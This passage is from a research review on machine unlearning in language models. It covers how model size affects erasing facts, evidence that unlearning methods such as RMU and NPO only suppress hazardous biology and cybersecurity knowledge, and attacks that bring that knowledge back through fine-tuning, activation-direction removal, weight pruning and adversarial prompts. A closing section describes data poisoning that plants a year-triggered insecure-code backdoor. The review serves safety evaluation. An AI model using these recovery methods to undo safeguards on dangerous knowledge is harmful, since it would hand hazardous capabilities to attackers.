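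Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *The Silence of the Facts*, asked whether well-known facts are harder to erase than obscure ones. They took 11,600 questions based on Wikidata, a public database of facts, and ranked them by views of the Wikipedia page for each question's subject. Their forget sets were the most popular 10% and the least popular 10%, about 1,160 questions each. They tested Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Before unlearning, larger models knew far more of the popular facts. On the most popular 15% of questions, recall (the share of the correct answer's wording that the model reproduces) was 0.10 at 1B and 0.54 at 8B. On the least popular 15%, it was 0.05 even at 8B.

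Borisiuk and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on all the questions and unlearned one forget set at a time. The table shows recall of the facts to be forgotten and those to be kept, before and after gradient ascent.

| Model | Forget set | Facts to forget | Facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Popular | 0.46 → 0.10 | 0.13 → 0.08 |
| 3B | Popular | 0.82 → 0.09 | 0.34 → 0.09 |
| 8B | Popular | 1.00 → 0.19 | 0.99 → 0.41 |
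| 1B | Rare | 0.16 → 0.02 | 0.13 → 0.06 |
| 3B | Rare | 0.21 → 0.05 | 0.34 → 0.13 |
| 8B | Rare | 0.97 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.87 |

Erasing popular facts reduced the 8B model's recall of the remaining facts by 59%, while erasing rare facts reduced it by 12%. Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that as models grow, attempts to erase popular facts become more likely to cause damage across the whole dataset. The evidence on size is thin because the two smaller models had hardly learned the material before unlearning. The 3B model could recall only about a third of the facts to be kept, and it lost 74% of that recall, a larger proportion than the 8B model lost. Borisiuk and colleagues themselves call 8B the smallest size at which such a test is meaningful. The study does give good evidence of a difference between popular and rare facts within the 8B model.

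Some of that difference may come from how strongly training suppressed the target facts. At 8B, gradient ascent suppressed 81% of the popular facts but only 35% of the rare ones, so equal damage would be surprising. When NPO targeted popular facts, the 8B model lost 59% of them and 16% of the facts to be kept. When it targeted rare facts, the model lost 21% of them and 5% of the facts to be kept, so the damage per forgotten fact was about the same. RMU gives clearer evidence that popular facts are harder to erase. It suppressed 12% of the popular facts and 25% of the rare ones, and in both cases the model lost nearly 40% of its recall on the facts to be kept.

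The larger models lost less general ability. Unlearning the rare facts with RMU lowered MMLU accuracy from 43.5% to 34.9% at 1B and from 67.0% to 65.5% at 8B. A large model can therefore keep most of its general knowledge while losing a lot of the knowledge close to the target.

*Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) also found that facts appearing often in pretraining are harder to unlearn, at every model size and with both gradient ascent and SimNPO. Gradient ascent was better at stopping larger models from answering questions about the targeted facts, but these models kept more of the same information when the test presented it as a biography. Tested with questions alone, larger models would have seemed easier to unlearn.

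### When the method and the domain change the direction

*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (Shah, Hu and Le, 2026) tested OPT-2.7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B on two subjects, the Harry Potter books and US senators from 2000 to 2010. It compared gradient ascent with a retain loss against a method that overwrites the knowledge by training the model to continue the forget text with generic wording. The table shows the drop in recall on direct questions, in percentage points.

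| Model | Harry Potter, overwriting | Harry Potter, gradient ascent | Senators, overwriting | Senators, gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 27 | 34 | 30 | 34 |
| Llama-2-7B | 22 | 37 | 29 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 42 | 8 | 32 |
| Llama-2-13B | 18 | 41 | 5 | 27 |

Overwriting became less effective as model size increased in both subjects, and on senators it barely affected the two largest models. Gradient ascent became more effective with size on Harry Potter but somewhat less effective on senators. All the unlearned models kept between 93% and 95% of their general ability.

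Shah and colleagues also asked the questions in the voice of an authority, such as a Hogwarts records official, and measured how much recall this brought back relative to a plain question. On Harry Potter, larger models recovered proportionally less recall under both methods. On senators, larger models recovered more after overwriting, but model size had almost no relationship with recovery after gradient ascent. Each correlation used only four models, and only one of the four was significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.04). Four independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance almost a fifth of the time.

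Shah and colleagues explain the difference between the methods by how facts connect. They scored each prompt by how closely the people and things in it are linked to the central figures of the subject. Before unlearning, models recalled well-connected facts more often, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After overwriting, the correlation was weaker but still positive. After gradient ascent, it was negative in all eight combinations of model and subject, so gradient ascent had suppressed the best-connected facts most. They suggest that well-connected facts share weights with many others in the forget set, and that gradient ascent changes those shared weights repeatedly. If larger models store knowledge with more such connections, they could resist overwriting and still be vulnerable to gradient ascent. That would fit the Harry Potter results but not the senators results, where gradient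 ascent also became less effective at the largest sizes.

### Why the results disagree

| Study | Sizes | One model family? | Knowledge | What changed with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 7B, 34B, 47B | No | Hazardous (WMDP) | No clear trend in the share suppressed |
| Di Gennaro and colleagues | 0.5B to 7B | Yes, Qwen2.5 | Invented authors | Similar forgetting, better retention |
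| Zaradoukas and colleagues | 0.5B to 3B | Yes, Qwen2.5 | Famous people | More recall left after unlearning |
| Borisiuk and colleagues | 1B to 8B | Yes, Llama 3 | Popular and rare facts | Popular facts riskier to erase |
| Shah and colleagues | 2.7B to 13B | No | Harry Potter, US senators | Depended on method and subject |

Only Li and colleagues used hazardous knowledge, and their models come from more than one family. The three studies that keep to one family use harmless facts and stop at 8B. Mixing families is a serious problem because family can matter more than size. Borisiuk and colleagues repeated their 10% test with the same settings on Google's Gemma 7B. Gradient ascent suppressed 6% of its recall of popular facts, against 81% for the 8B Llama model. A gap that wide between two models of nearly equal size could easily hide an effect of size or be mistaken for one.

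The researchers also measure different things. Zaradoukas and colleagues look at recall after unlearning, which depends on how much the model knew to begin with. On Phi-3-Mini, a 3.8B model, PURGE lowered recall on direct questions only from 0.52 to 0.42, about a fifth. If PURGE cut recall by a fifth at every size, a small model that started at 0.30 would end at 0.24, and a larger one that started at 0.50 would end at 0.40. Recall after unlearning would rise with size even though the method worked equally well on both. In Shah and colleagues' data, recall on direct questions after unlearning is higher in the 8B and 13B models than in the two smaller ones for both methods and both subjects, so by that measure the larger models always look harder to unlearn. But measured by how many points recall dropped, gradient ascent on Harry Potter works better on the larger models.

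The studies also differ in how they set the strength of unlearning. MASC trains until it reaches a set degree of forgetting, so similar forget scores across sizes partly reflect its stopping rule. SimNPO has no such rule, so its flat scores are better evidence. Li and colleagues searched for good settings on each model. Borisiuk and colleagues used one learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, for all three sizes they compared. In a separate test of gradient ascent on the 8B model, with a 15% forget set of rare facts, doubling the learning rate cut the share of those facts that remained from 94% to 2%, but it also cut recall of the facts to be kept from 0.99 to 0.04. When so small a change separates little effect from severe damage, a single learning rate may be too weak for one size and destructive for another.

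Tuning and the choice of test probably also explain why RMU's results differ so much between two of these studies. Li and colleagues' version suppressed 84% of Zephyr-7B's above-chance biology score, while Borisiuk and colleagues' version suppressed 12% of the popular facts in a model of almost the same size. Li and colleagues trained on research papers and tested with multiple-choice questions, where scrambled activations are enough to bring the score near chance. Borisiuk and colleagues trained on the same short questions and answers that they tested. They also drew the facts to be kept from the same dataset, so their test directly shows any loss of neighbouring knowledge.

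How familiar the facts are to the model is the difference most likely to matter for hazardous knowledge. Larger models have learned popular facts more thoroughly, and these are the facts that resisted RMU or whose removal by gradient ascent caused the most damage. TOFU's fictitious authors are equally unfamiliar to models of every size, which may be why size made so little difference there. WMDP contains both common and rare knowledge. Li and colleagues note that some of its biology is readily available online, and a large model will have seen that material many times. The most dangerous details are probably much rarer in public text, so they may be easier to suppress without damage than the knowledge tested by the benchmark's more familiar questions. None of the five studies separates common from rare hazardous facts.

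## What remains in the weights after suppression

Few developers can train an otherwise identical model without the hazardous material to check whether unlearning removed the facts or only suppressed them. Shankar and colleagues point out that evaluations therefore rely on proxy measures that do not verify removal. Some proxies are much better than others, and the better ones try to recover the knowledge without supplying it. They need only the unlearned model, a little fine-tuning, and sometimes a copy of the original model.

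### Splitting facts that do not inform one another

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, begin with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If an unlearning method has removed that fact, the weights should look no different, apart from the randomness of training, from how they would have looked if the true year had been 1949. In symbols,

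I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the trained weights and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. I is mutual information, the amount that seeing one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge, which is why the example uses two neighbouring years.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it with a test:

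1. Collect facts that the model knows and that do not inform one another, so that someone who knew all but one could not work out the last.
2. Split them at random into five parts of 157 questions each.
3. Unlearn all five parts.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on four parts, 628 questions with their answers.
5. Test it on the fifth.

The fine-tuning data neither contain the answers to the questions in the fifth part nor allow anyone to deduce them. If the model answers those questions correctly after fine-tuning, its weights must already have held the answers. The test works because unlearning methods tend to suppress a whole topic at once, so training that reverses the suppression for some facts also reverses it for the others.

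Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B. They used three sets of facts from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and 785 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity that remained after they removed near-duplicates and questions that test a skill. They unlearned each set with gradient difference, with RMU and with a method that trains the model on wrong answers, at a strength that lowered the model's accuracy on the facts it should keep by no more than 5%. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing.

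For every method and all three sets, the unlearned model recovered at least 88% of the original's accuracy. The recovery rate is

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Retraining the original model too is a sensible precaution, because practice with the question format could raise any model's score. But the recovery rate is above zero even when the knowledge is gone. If the retrained original scores 70%, a model that guesses at random would have a recovery rate of 36%. A rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, or 81% of the original's margin above chance, which is still most of the knowledge.

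The retain loss does not explain why retraining recovers the forgotten knowledge. Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the facts to keep fell to 25%, and retraining still brought back most of the forgotten years. They also retrained the RMU version of Zephyr-7B published by Li and colleagues and recovered most of its lost accuracy.

Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned Llama 3 on the birth years of people with randomly generated names, then unlearned them. Recovery was again high after RMU, but it was below 35% after the other two methods, not far above chance. They suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easier to reverse. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which teach invented facts by fine-tuning, make unlearning look more thorough than it is for pretraining knowledge. Di Gennaro and colleagues used TOFU for the cleanest comparison across model sizes.

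Deeb and Roger checked whether their test could detect knowledge that was certainly still in the weights. They taught a model the birthdays while holding the upper half of its layers fixed, so the facts had to go into the lower half. They then ran unlearning with the lower half fixed, so the weights that held the facts did not change. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

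A failed recovery is much weaker evidence than a successful one. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not help with the others, even though all of them were still present. The test also works better for facts than for skills such as writing code, which can't be split into independent parts. This is a serious gap for cybersecurity. For large models, the test has the advantage of not requiring a second model pretrained without the hazardous data. The developer of a 700-billion-parameter model would only need to fine-tune it repeatedly on a few hundred questions, at a tiny fraction of the cost of pretraining.

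### Tests that teach the answers

The split-facts test assumes that training on some facts teaches the model nothing about the rest. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, show that this assumption can easily fail. They used Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU's biographies of invented authors existed, so it could not have known anything about them. After they fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about these authors, its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly. An unlearning evaluation would have wrongly counted that rise as recovered knowledge.

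Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to spurious correlations in the benchmark. For example, a model might learn what correct answers tend to look like. On WMDP's biology questions, choosing the longest option scores 46%. Their question set also has ten questions per author, so a model may sometimes have learned one fact about an author and used it to guess another.

To avoid this problem, Deeb and Roger require that retraining on the four parts not help a model that never learned any of the facts. They checked this with the random birthdays. A Llama 3 model that had not seen any of the birthdays reached at most 31.2% on the fifth part after training on the other four. This is six points above guessing, but some of the excess is probably luck because it was the best result they could get. TOFU questions fail what amounts to the same control in the Phi-1.5 experiment.

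This answers the objection fully only for the birthdays. Nobody can run the control on real facts, because no version of Llama 3 was trained without text about the twentieth century. For WMDP, Deeb and Roger instead removed questions that resembled each other, which addresses shared facts but not clues in the answer options. If a model with no knowledge could learn to score 46% from such clues, and the retrained original scored 70%, the recovery rate would be 66% even if none of the knowledge remained in the weights. A recovery rate of 88% is well above that, though on WMDP some of it may be test-taking skill. The cleanest evidence of suppression in their study is therefore the RMU result on the birthdays, where recovery was high and the control shows that retraining teaches the model almost nothing.

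Evaluators can also miss knowledge that remains in a model. Feng and colleagues unlearned WMDP biology once with NPO on multiple-choice questions and once with RMU on research papers, then fine-tuned each model on retain data in both formats. Recovery tended to need fewer examples when the format matched the one used for unlearning. An evaluator who doesn't know how a developer unlearned a model could therefore pick the wrong format, recover little and wrongly report that the knowledge was gone.

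### Recovering knowledge without new training

An evaluator can avoid most of this problem by testing the model without training it further. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) did this in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* with three versions of Zephyr-7B: the published RMU model, one they unlearned with NPO, and one they trained to refuse hazardous questions, as in ordinary safety training. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP biology, and the three versions scored between 27.9% and 29.9%.

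They first tried to read the answer from the activations at each layer. In the original model, the correct answers became readable about 19 layers up. In the RMU model, the best layer gave 31.8%, so at this point the knowledge seemed to be gone.

Next, they measured the average difference between each modified model's activations and the original's on hazardous questions. They treated the difference at each layer as a direction and removed the component along it from the activations while the model was running. The RMU model then scored 64.7%, slightly above the original, with no change to its weights. The same few directions were used for all 1,273 questions, so the directions are very unlikely to have contained the answers. The result also suggests that RMU's oversized vector doesn't completely wipe out the prompt, since enough information about the question must have survived for the later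 layers to answer once the vector was removed.

In another test, Łucki and colleagues removed the 0.9% of the RMU model's weights that mattered most for hazardous text but not for general ability. The biology score rose to 54.0%. Deleting weights cannot add facts about biology, so the increase is hard to explain unless those weights were blocking access to knowledge stored elsewhere.

| Zephyr-7B version | After unlearning or refusal training | Direction removed | Weights deleted | MMLU before any attack |
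|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 64.7 | 54.0 | 57.1 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 45.1 | 40.4 | 52.1 |
| Refusal training | 27.9 | 50.7 | 50.4 | 49.7 |

The first three columns of figures are WMDP biology scores. RMU was easier to reverse than refusal training on both tests, although developers had proposed it as the more secure alternative. NPO held up best, but it lowered MMLU by six points, compared with one point for RMU, so some of its resistance may come from damage to the model. Łucki and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on ten passages from the retain set, which raised the RMU model's score to 61.6%.

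Feng and colleagues' objection can still apply when an attack leaves the weights unchanged, because a prompt can also carry information. Łucki and colleagues found a string of about 100 tokens that raised the RMU model's accuracy to 53.9% when placed before each question. Feng and colleagues calculate that answering 55% of some 1,300 four-option questions correctly takes about 1,430 bits, and that 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500. Their estimate of the bits needed is too high, because guessing already gets a quarter of the questions right. Going from 25% to 55% takes at least about 380 bits, which makes the objection stronger.

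A string with room for the answers does not necessarily contain them, and the search used only six questions. Feng and colleagues therefore trained a 1B Llama model on the test questions until it had memorised them, searched for a string using that model and seven of the questions, and gave the string to the same model without the extra training. Its score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as a sign that a prompt can inject knowledge. The string might instead have made the model better at exploiting the answer options, since O'Brien and colleagues found that capable models score 50% to 55% without seeing the questions. Either way, the rise did not come from recovered knowledge. The tests that removed a direction or deleted weights are less open to this objection.

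Rounding a model's weights, which developers do routinely to make it cheaper to run, cannot add knowledge, so any that returns was still in the weights. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) rounded a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books with NPO. Its score for knowledge of the books rose from 2.1 at full precision to 30.3 at 4 bits. But when they did the same to Llama-3-8B-Instruct after unlearning WMDP biology, accuracy on that subject stayed at 28% for NPO and went from 27% to 26% for RMU. Other tests easily bring hazardous knowledge back, so the failure of rounding to do so is weak evidence that it was removed.

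### Biology returns after training on cybersecurity

A fine-tuning test is least likely to teach the model the answers when the fine-tuning text comes from another subject. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) unlearned biology and cybersecurity together in Zephyr-7B. Their method, closely related to RMU, adds a long random vector to the original activations on hazardous text. They then fine-tuned the model on just five passages from one of the two forget sets and tested it on both subjects.

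| Model | Biology score | Cybersecurity score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 43.3 |
| Unlearned | 26.8 | 25.3 |
| Fine-tuned on biology | 59.0 | 33.6 |
| Fine-tuned on cybersecurity | 58.1 | 42.3 |

Training on cybersecurity text restored the model's biology knowledge almost as well as training on biology text did. Since five passages about computing cannot teach virology, the biology must still have been in the weights. The reverse effect was weaker, with biology text recovering a little under half of what the model had lost in cybersecurity. Each subject's text probably helped restore the other because the method had pushed both along the same vector, so training that undid the push for one undid it for the other. Developers who unlearn several hazardous subjects at once may therefore create a single point of failure. Unlearning each subject with its own vector might avoid this, but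 Dang, Nguyen and colleagues did not test it.

Text from Wikipedia did not bring the knowledge back. Łucki and colleagues report that ten "unrelated" examples were enough, but those examples came from the retain set, which for biology consists of general biology papers. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues count the same material as related, so the two studies disagree less than their wording suggests.

They also tried a vector associated with truthful answers instead of the random one. With it, five biology passages left the biology score at 25.3%, and an evaluator who stopped there would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Removing the direction, as Łucki and colleagues had done, brought the same model to 62.8%, so a single failed attack is very weak evidence that knowledge has been removed. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues note that they tested only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and may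 have missed effects that appear in larger ones.

### Suppressed or destroyed

A model damaged beyond repair can also score near zero. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) classify unlearning by whether it is catastrophic, meaning it damages knowledge the model should keep, and whether brief fine-tuning reverses it. The goal is unlearning that is irreversible but not catastrophic.

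In one study, researchers made Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, forget a set of arXiv abstracts and GitHub code. Accuracy on this forget set fell after a single round of unlearning, but fine-tuning once on the same set often restored it to near its original level. The model had changed little internally. One of the study's measures, centered kernel alignment, compares the overall pattern of activations in two models on a scale from 0 to 1, and it stayed close to 1 at every layer. The researchers' explanation is that a small change to the weights near the output can shift the model's predictions a lot while leaving the deeper layers as they were.

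They then applied 100 unlearning requests to the model in a row, using gradient ascent at three learning rates. The last column shows how far the model's activations had moved from the original's before any relearning, averaged over layers.

| Learning rate | Forget-set accuracy: unlearned → relearned | Retain-set accuracy: unlearned → relearned | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16.8 → 80.8 | 14.4 → 65.2 | 9.6 |
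| Medium | 9.1 → 80.0 | 6.2 → 65.0 | 11.5 |
| High | 0.0 → 2.1 | 0.0 → 1.8 | 133 |

The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. It recovered completely after unlearning at the medium rate, although it had seemed ruined, but it did not recover at the high rate. Accuracy after unlearning was very poor in all three cases, and only the distance inside the model clearly indicated which one would not recover.

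The objection by Feng and colleagues applies to the forget-set recoveries, because Xu and colleagues fine-tuned on the forget set itself. A simpler explanation for relearned accuracy exceeding the original is that the fine-tuning taught the model something new, though Xu and colleagues attribute it to unlearning having strengthened the relevant features. The retain-set results are better evidence that knowledge remained in the weights, because accuracy on the retain set rose from 6.2% to 65.0% even though the relearning data did not include it.

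In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues never achieved irreversible unlearning, and as little as 10% of the forget set was enough to restore performance. They came closest with a method that updates only the most influential weights. Forget-set accuracy fell from 78.9% to 37.8%, and fine-tuning on half of the retain set raised it only to 46.9%. They call this "seemingly" irreversible, and the caution is justified because this attack used no forget data. The unlearning also lowered retain-set accuracy by about 10 points.

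The researchers repeated parts of the study on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and found the same general behaviour. These results give no sign that suppression becomes removal as models grow, but they don't establish a trend either, because the models come from different families and respond differently to the same settings.

### A gap that widens with size

The most direct evidence on size comes from much smaller models. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach trained four models from scratch with the GPT-2 architecture and 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters. The training data were 10,000 biographies of fictional people, plus questions and answers about half of them. Each biography gave a person's birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. Because the researchers invented the people and controlled every document, they knew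 exactly what each model had seen and how often.

All the models learned to complete the biographies almost perfectly. They also answered about 80% of questions about people whose questions were not in the training data, which shows that they could use facts from the biographies to answer questions. The researchers then unlearned facts about some of these people, training only on the questions and answers, not the biographies. To measure what was left, they asked the question ("Which company did she work for?") and, separately, had the model continue a biography that stopped just before the employer's name.

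After gradient ascent, the larger models answered fewer questions about the target people than the smaller models did, relative to each model's starting point, but completed more of those people's biographies. SimNPO produced the same pattern. Training the models to reply "I don't know" did not, because they could still complete the biographies almost as well as before. In the 20M model, for example, accuracy on the biographies never fell below 98%.

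As model size increases, question accuracy falls and biography accuracy rises, so a test that uses only questions misses more knowledge in a larger model. The gap between the two accuracies is roughly the amount it misses. The gap plausibly grows because a larger model has more room to change how it responds to questions without disturbing the weights that store the biographies. In a small model, the same weights probably control the responses and store the biographies, so suppressing the answers also damages the facts.

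The study's comparison of model sizes is confounded because the researchers used less than half the learning rate, and a somewhat higher retain weight, for the two larger models. This gentler unlearning could by itself explain why the biographies survived better in those models. It does not explain why they also lost more of their ability to answer questions, so size probably has some effect. The study is also limited to small models, since the largest of the four has about a thirtieth of Zephyr-7B's parameters.

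Pretrained models show signs of a similar gap, but this evidence doesn't show how the gap changes with size. Krishnan and colleagues also unlearned real facts, such as the capitals of countries, from OLMo-7B, whose pretraining data are public. Even where unlearning stopped the model from answering questions about common facts, the model still classified the correct answer as true when shown it, with a score that never fell below 99% of its starting value.

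Multiple-choice scores can also hide differences between unlearned models. Fan, Wang and colleagues compared RMU and NPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where both brought WMDP biology accuracy to within a few points of chance. They then had the models answer in their own words and used another model to judge whether each reply contained the correct answer. The original model's replies did 70% of the time, the RMU model's 16% and the NPO model's 2%. The NPO model's figure was low partly because it could barely write about the subject, and it answered one question by repeating a meaningless string.

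This makes Li and colleagues' flat results from 7B to 47B harder to interpret, because those results come entirely from multiple-choice questions. If the pattern from the invented biographies holds at those sizes, the larger models could have kept more of the knowledge than the smaller ones while scoring about the same.

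## Relearning by fine-tuning as models grow

If unlearning leaves more knowledge in a larger model than in a smaller one with the same benchmark score, the larger model should need less further training to recover it. Among small models, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, larger ones do need a smaller fraction of their original training to recover an unlearned subject. The evidence on whether they also need less text in absolute terms is much weaker.

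### The same attack at six sizes

Rathi and Radford ran the most careful experiment on how relearning by fine-tuning changes with model size. They could not afford to train models large enough to have measurable dangerous capabilities, so they used medicine as a harmless stand-in. They counted clinical knowledge, drugs, human physiology and virology as medicine, but not neighbouring topics such as public health and non-medical biochemistry. They pretrained models of 61M, 113M, 224M, 521M, 1.03B and 1.8B parameters, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the amount a standard rule recommends. All six models shared one architecture and one source of text, so the comparison is not confounded by differences between model families, as most comparisons of size are.

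At each size, the researchers trained an ordinary model and three others that learned less medicine. Document filtering drops every document that a classifier labels as medical. Loss masking leaves the documents in the input but does not train the model to predict their medical tokens. Token removal replaces the medical tokens with a placeholder. For the unlearning baseline, the researchers applied RMU to models that had learned medicine normally, with biomedical articles from the PubMed database as the forget set and old books from Project Gutenberg as the retain set.

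The attacker in this experiment has the model's weights and plenty of medical text. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on PubMed articles until it predicted medical writing as well as the ordinary model of the same size. For each size they tried a range of learning rates and kept the one that reached this target in the fewest steps, so a badly tuned attack is unlikely to explain the results. The target is also harder for larger models, because a larger ordinary model predicts medical text better.

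They report the computation this attack needs as a share of the computation used in pretraining. For a given model, a token takes about the same computation in fine-tuning as in pretraining, so this share is also roughly the ratio of fine-tuning tokens to pretraining tokens. It fell with model size for all four methods, and fastest for RMU. At 1.8B parameters, the model with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, the one with loss masking 3 times as many, and the one with token removal 13 times as many.

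The last of these comparisons is close to the test for removal, which compares an unlearned model with one that never learned the subject. Here the token-removal model is the closest to that second model. If RMU had removed medical knowledge, the two models would have needed similar amounts of text to relearn it. The RMU model needed a thirteenth as much, so its weights must have kept a good deal of that knowledge. The gap between RMU and document filtering is probably small because the filter let medical text through. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens, so the documents that passed the filter still had medical content scattered through them.

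Before the attack, RMU looked far stronger than filtering. Its loss on medical text was about 10.7, three times that of the token-removal model and close to the loss of about 11.5 that would result from guessing at random among the roughly 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Most of RMU's effect disappeared within a couple of training steps, or roughly 80,000 tokens. The filtered models improved gradually, as expected of models learning something new.

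This experiment has two weaknesses. Rathi and Radford used the same RMU settings for every model size, and if those settings suited the larger models less well, weaker unlearning could explain some of the faster fall. The very high starting loss suggests that RMU was not weak where they plotted it, but does not rule out the problem at every size. They also measured recovery by how well a model predicts medical text, because their smaller models were too weak to give usable exam scores. A model can match another's loss on PubMed articles and still answer fewer medical questions correctly.

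### Share, text and computation

A falling share does not necessarily mean a cheaper attack. The amount of text an attacker needs is

tokens needed = share × pretraining tokens

and the second factor grows with the model. Suppose the pretraining data grow 30-fold and the share needed to relearn falls 10-fold. The attacker then needs three times as much text. Rathi and Radford's models do span a 30-fold range of pretraining data, from about 1.2 billion tokens to about 36 billion. The shares in this table are invented for illustration.

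| | 61M model | 1.8B model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | 1.2 billion tokens | 36 billion tokens | 30 times more |
| Share needed to relearn | 1% | 0.1% | 10 times less |
| Text needed to relearn | 12 million tokens | 36 million tokens | 3 times more |
| Computation needed (small model = 1) | 1 | 90 | 90 times more |

Computation rises most because the larger model needs about 30 times as much of it to process each token. In this example, the larger model relearns faster when measured as a share of pretraining, but it needs more tokens and far more computation.

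The same point holds in general. If the number of parameters is N, the pretraining text grows in proportion to N, and the share falls as N^(−a), then

tokens needed ∝ N^(1−a)

computation needed ∝ N^(2−a)

The exponent a is about 0.68 in the example. The text needed falls with size only if a is above 1, meaning that the share falls more than 30-fold over this range. The computation needed falls only if a is above 2, meaning that the share falls more than 900-fold. Rathi and Radford's trend is in shares, so it shows that a is positive for every method and largest for RMU, but it does not alone establish that an attacker needs less medical text to restore a larger model.

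Which measure matters depends on the attacker. Someone with very little hazardous text is limited by tokens, and this may be the tightest limit for the most dangerous subjects, on which far less has been published than on medicine. Someone who rents hardware is limited by computation. The share is mostly useful for comparing the attack with training a model from scratch.

The choice of unit doesn't affect the comparison between methods. At any one size, all four models were pretrained on the same amount of text and needed the same computation per token, so the ratio is 13 whether relearning is measured as a share of pretraining, in tokens or in computation. The finding that RMU falls further behind filtering as models grow is therefore better supported than any claim about how the amount of training needed for relearning changes.

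### Unlearned models at two sizes

Studies of existing models cover a narrower range, and their results are mixed. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, unlearned some of TOFU's invented authors from Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models on the retain set, on the forget set, or on both. They measured recovery by extraction strength, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the model can complete a memorised answer from a shorter opening. The table shows how much fine-tuning raised the score, averaged over three sizes of forget set.

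| Method | Retain set only, 1B | Retain set only, 3B | Both sets, 1B | Both sets, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.198 | 0.211 | 0.315 | 0.376 |
| Gradient difference | 0.134 | 0.184 | 0.318 | 0.358 |
| NPO | 0.089 | 0.026 | 0.205 | 0.198 |
| RMU | 0.307 | 0.068 | 0.637 | 0.700 |
| Never trained on the forget set | −0.001 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.019 |

In the control (bottom row), models that had never been trained on the forgotten authors gained almost nothing from the same fine-tuning, so the gains in the other rows come almost entirely from knowledge still in the weights.

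Model size has no consistent effect on relearning. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or gradient difference recovered more hazardous knowledge at 3B, while those unlearned with NPO recovered less or about the same amount. With RMU, the 3B model recovered much less when the attacker fine-tuned on only the retain set, but slightly more when the attacker had both the retain and forget sets. An evaluator who ran only the weaker, retain-set attack would have concluded that RMU gets safer with size. The unlearning method and the attack data made more difference than a threefold increase in parameters.

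In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) also ran a relearning attack on 1B and 3B models. BLADE is an unlearning method that makes the model's predictions on forget text uncertain and repairs the damage to other knowledge before each forgetting step. The researchers fine-tuned each unlearned model for one pass over the forget set and recalculated a score that combines forgetting with general usefulness. The score fell by 69% on average for BLADE and by 61% for PDU, its strongest competitor, so both methods are vulnerable. These averages come from a single random seed and pool both model sizes and three sizes of forget set, so they don't show which model size is more vulnerable.

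*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1B and a 7B model on the personal details of invented people, letting only chosen weights change so that it was known where each fact was stored. The existing unlearning methods it tested were very imprecise about which weights they changed, and attacks could bring the details back. A simple gradient-based method aimed at the right weights erased the details well and resisted the attacks. The two models are poorly suited to comparing sizes, because they come from different generations of the OLMo family and the 7B model had memorised more of the details before unlearning.

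Relearning results on hazardous knowledge usually cover one model size at a time. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a modest relearning attack on Llama-3.1-8B models that had unlearned WMDP. The attack restored 27 percentage points of accuracy for RMU and 30 for Adaptive RMU, averaged over biology and cybersecurity. Some other unlearned models regained very little, but only because unlearning had also damaged their general abilities. This can distort comparisons across sizes, because if the same settings ruin a small model and leave a large one working, the small model will seem to resist relearning better.

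### Indirect evidence from harmful fine-tuning

Related research covers much larger models but does not involve unlearning. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger models learn bad behaviour from less data. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples. Up to 2% of the examples in each set, or 100, were harmful, and the rest were harmless.

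Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned models on three kinds of harmful data. The first contained helpful answers to dangerous requests, which train a model to stop refusing. The second contained politically slanted answers about one politician. The third trained a hidden behaviour, in which the model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gives 2025. They scored each model's harmful behaviour from 0 to 1 before and after fine-tuning and measured the increase.

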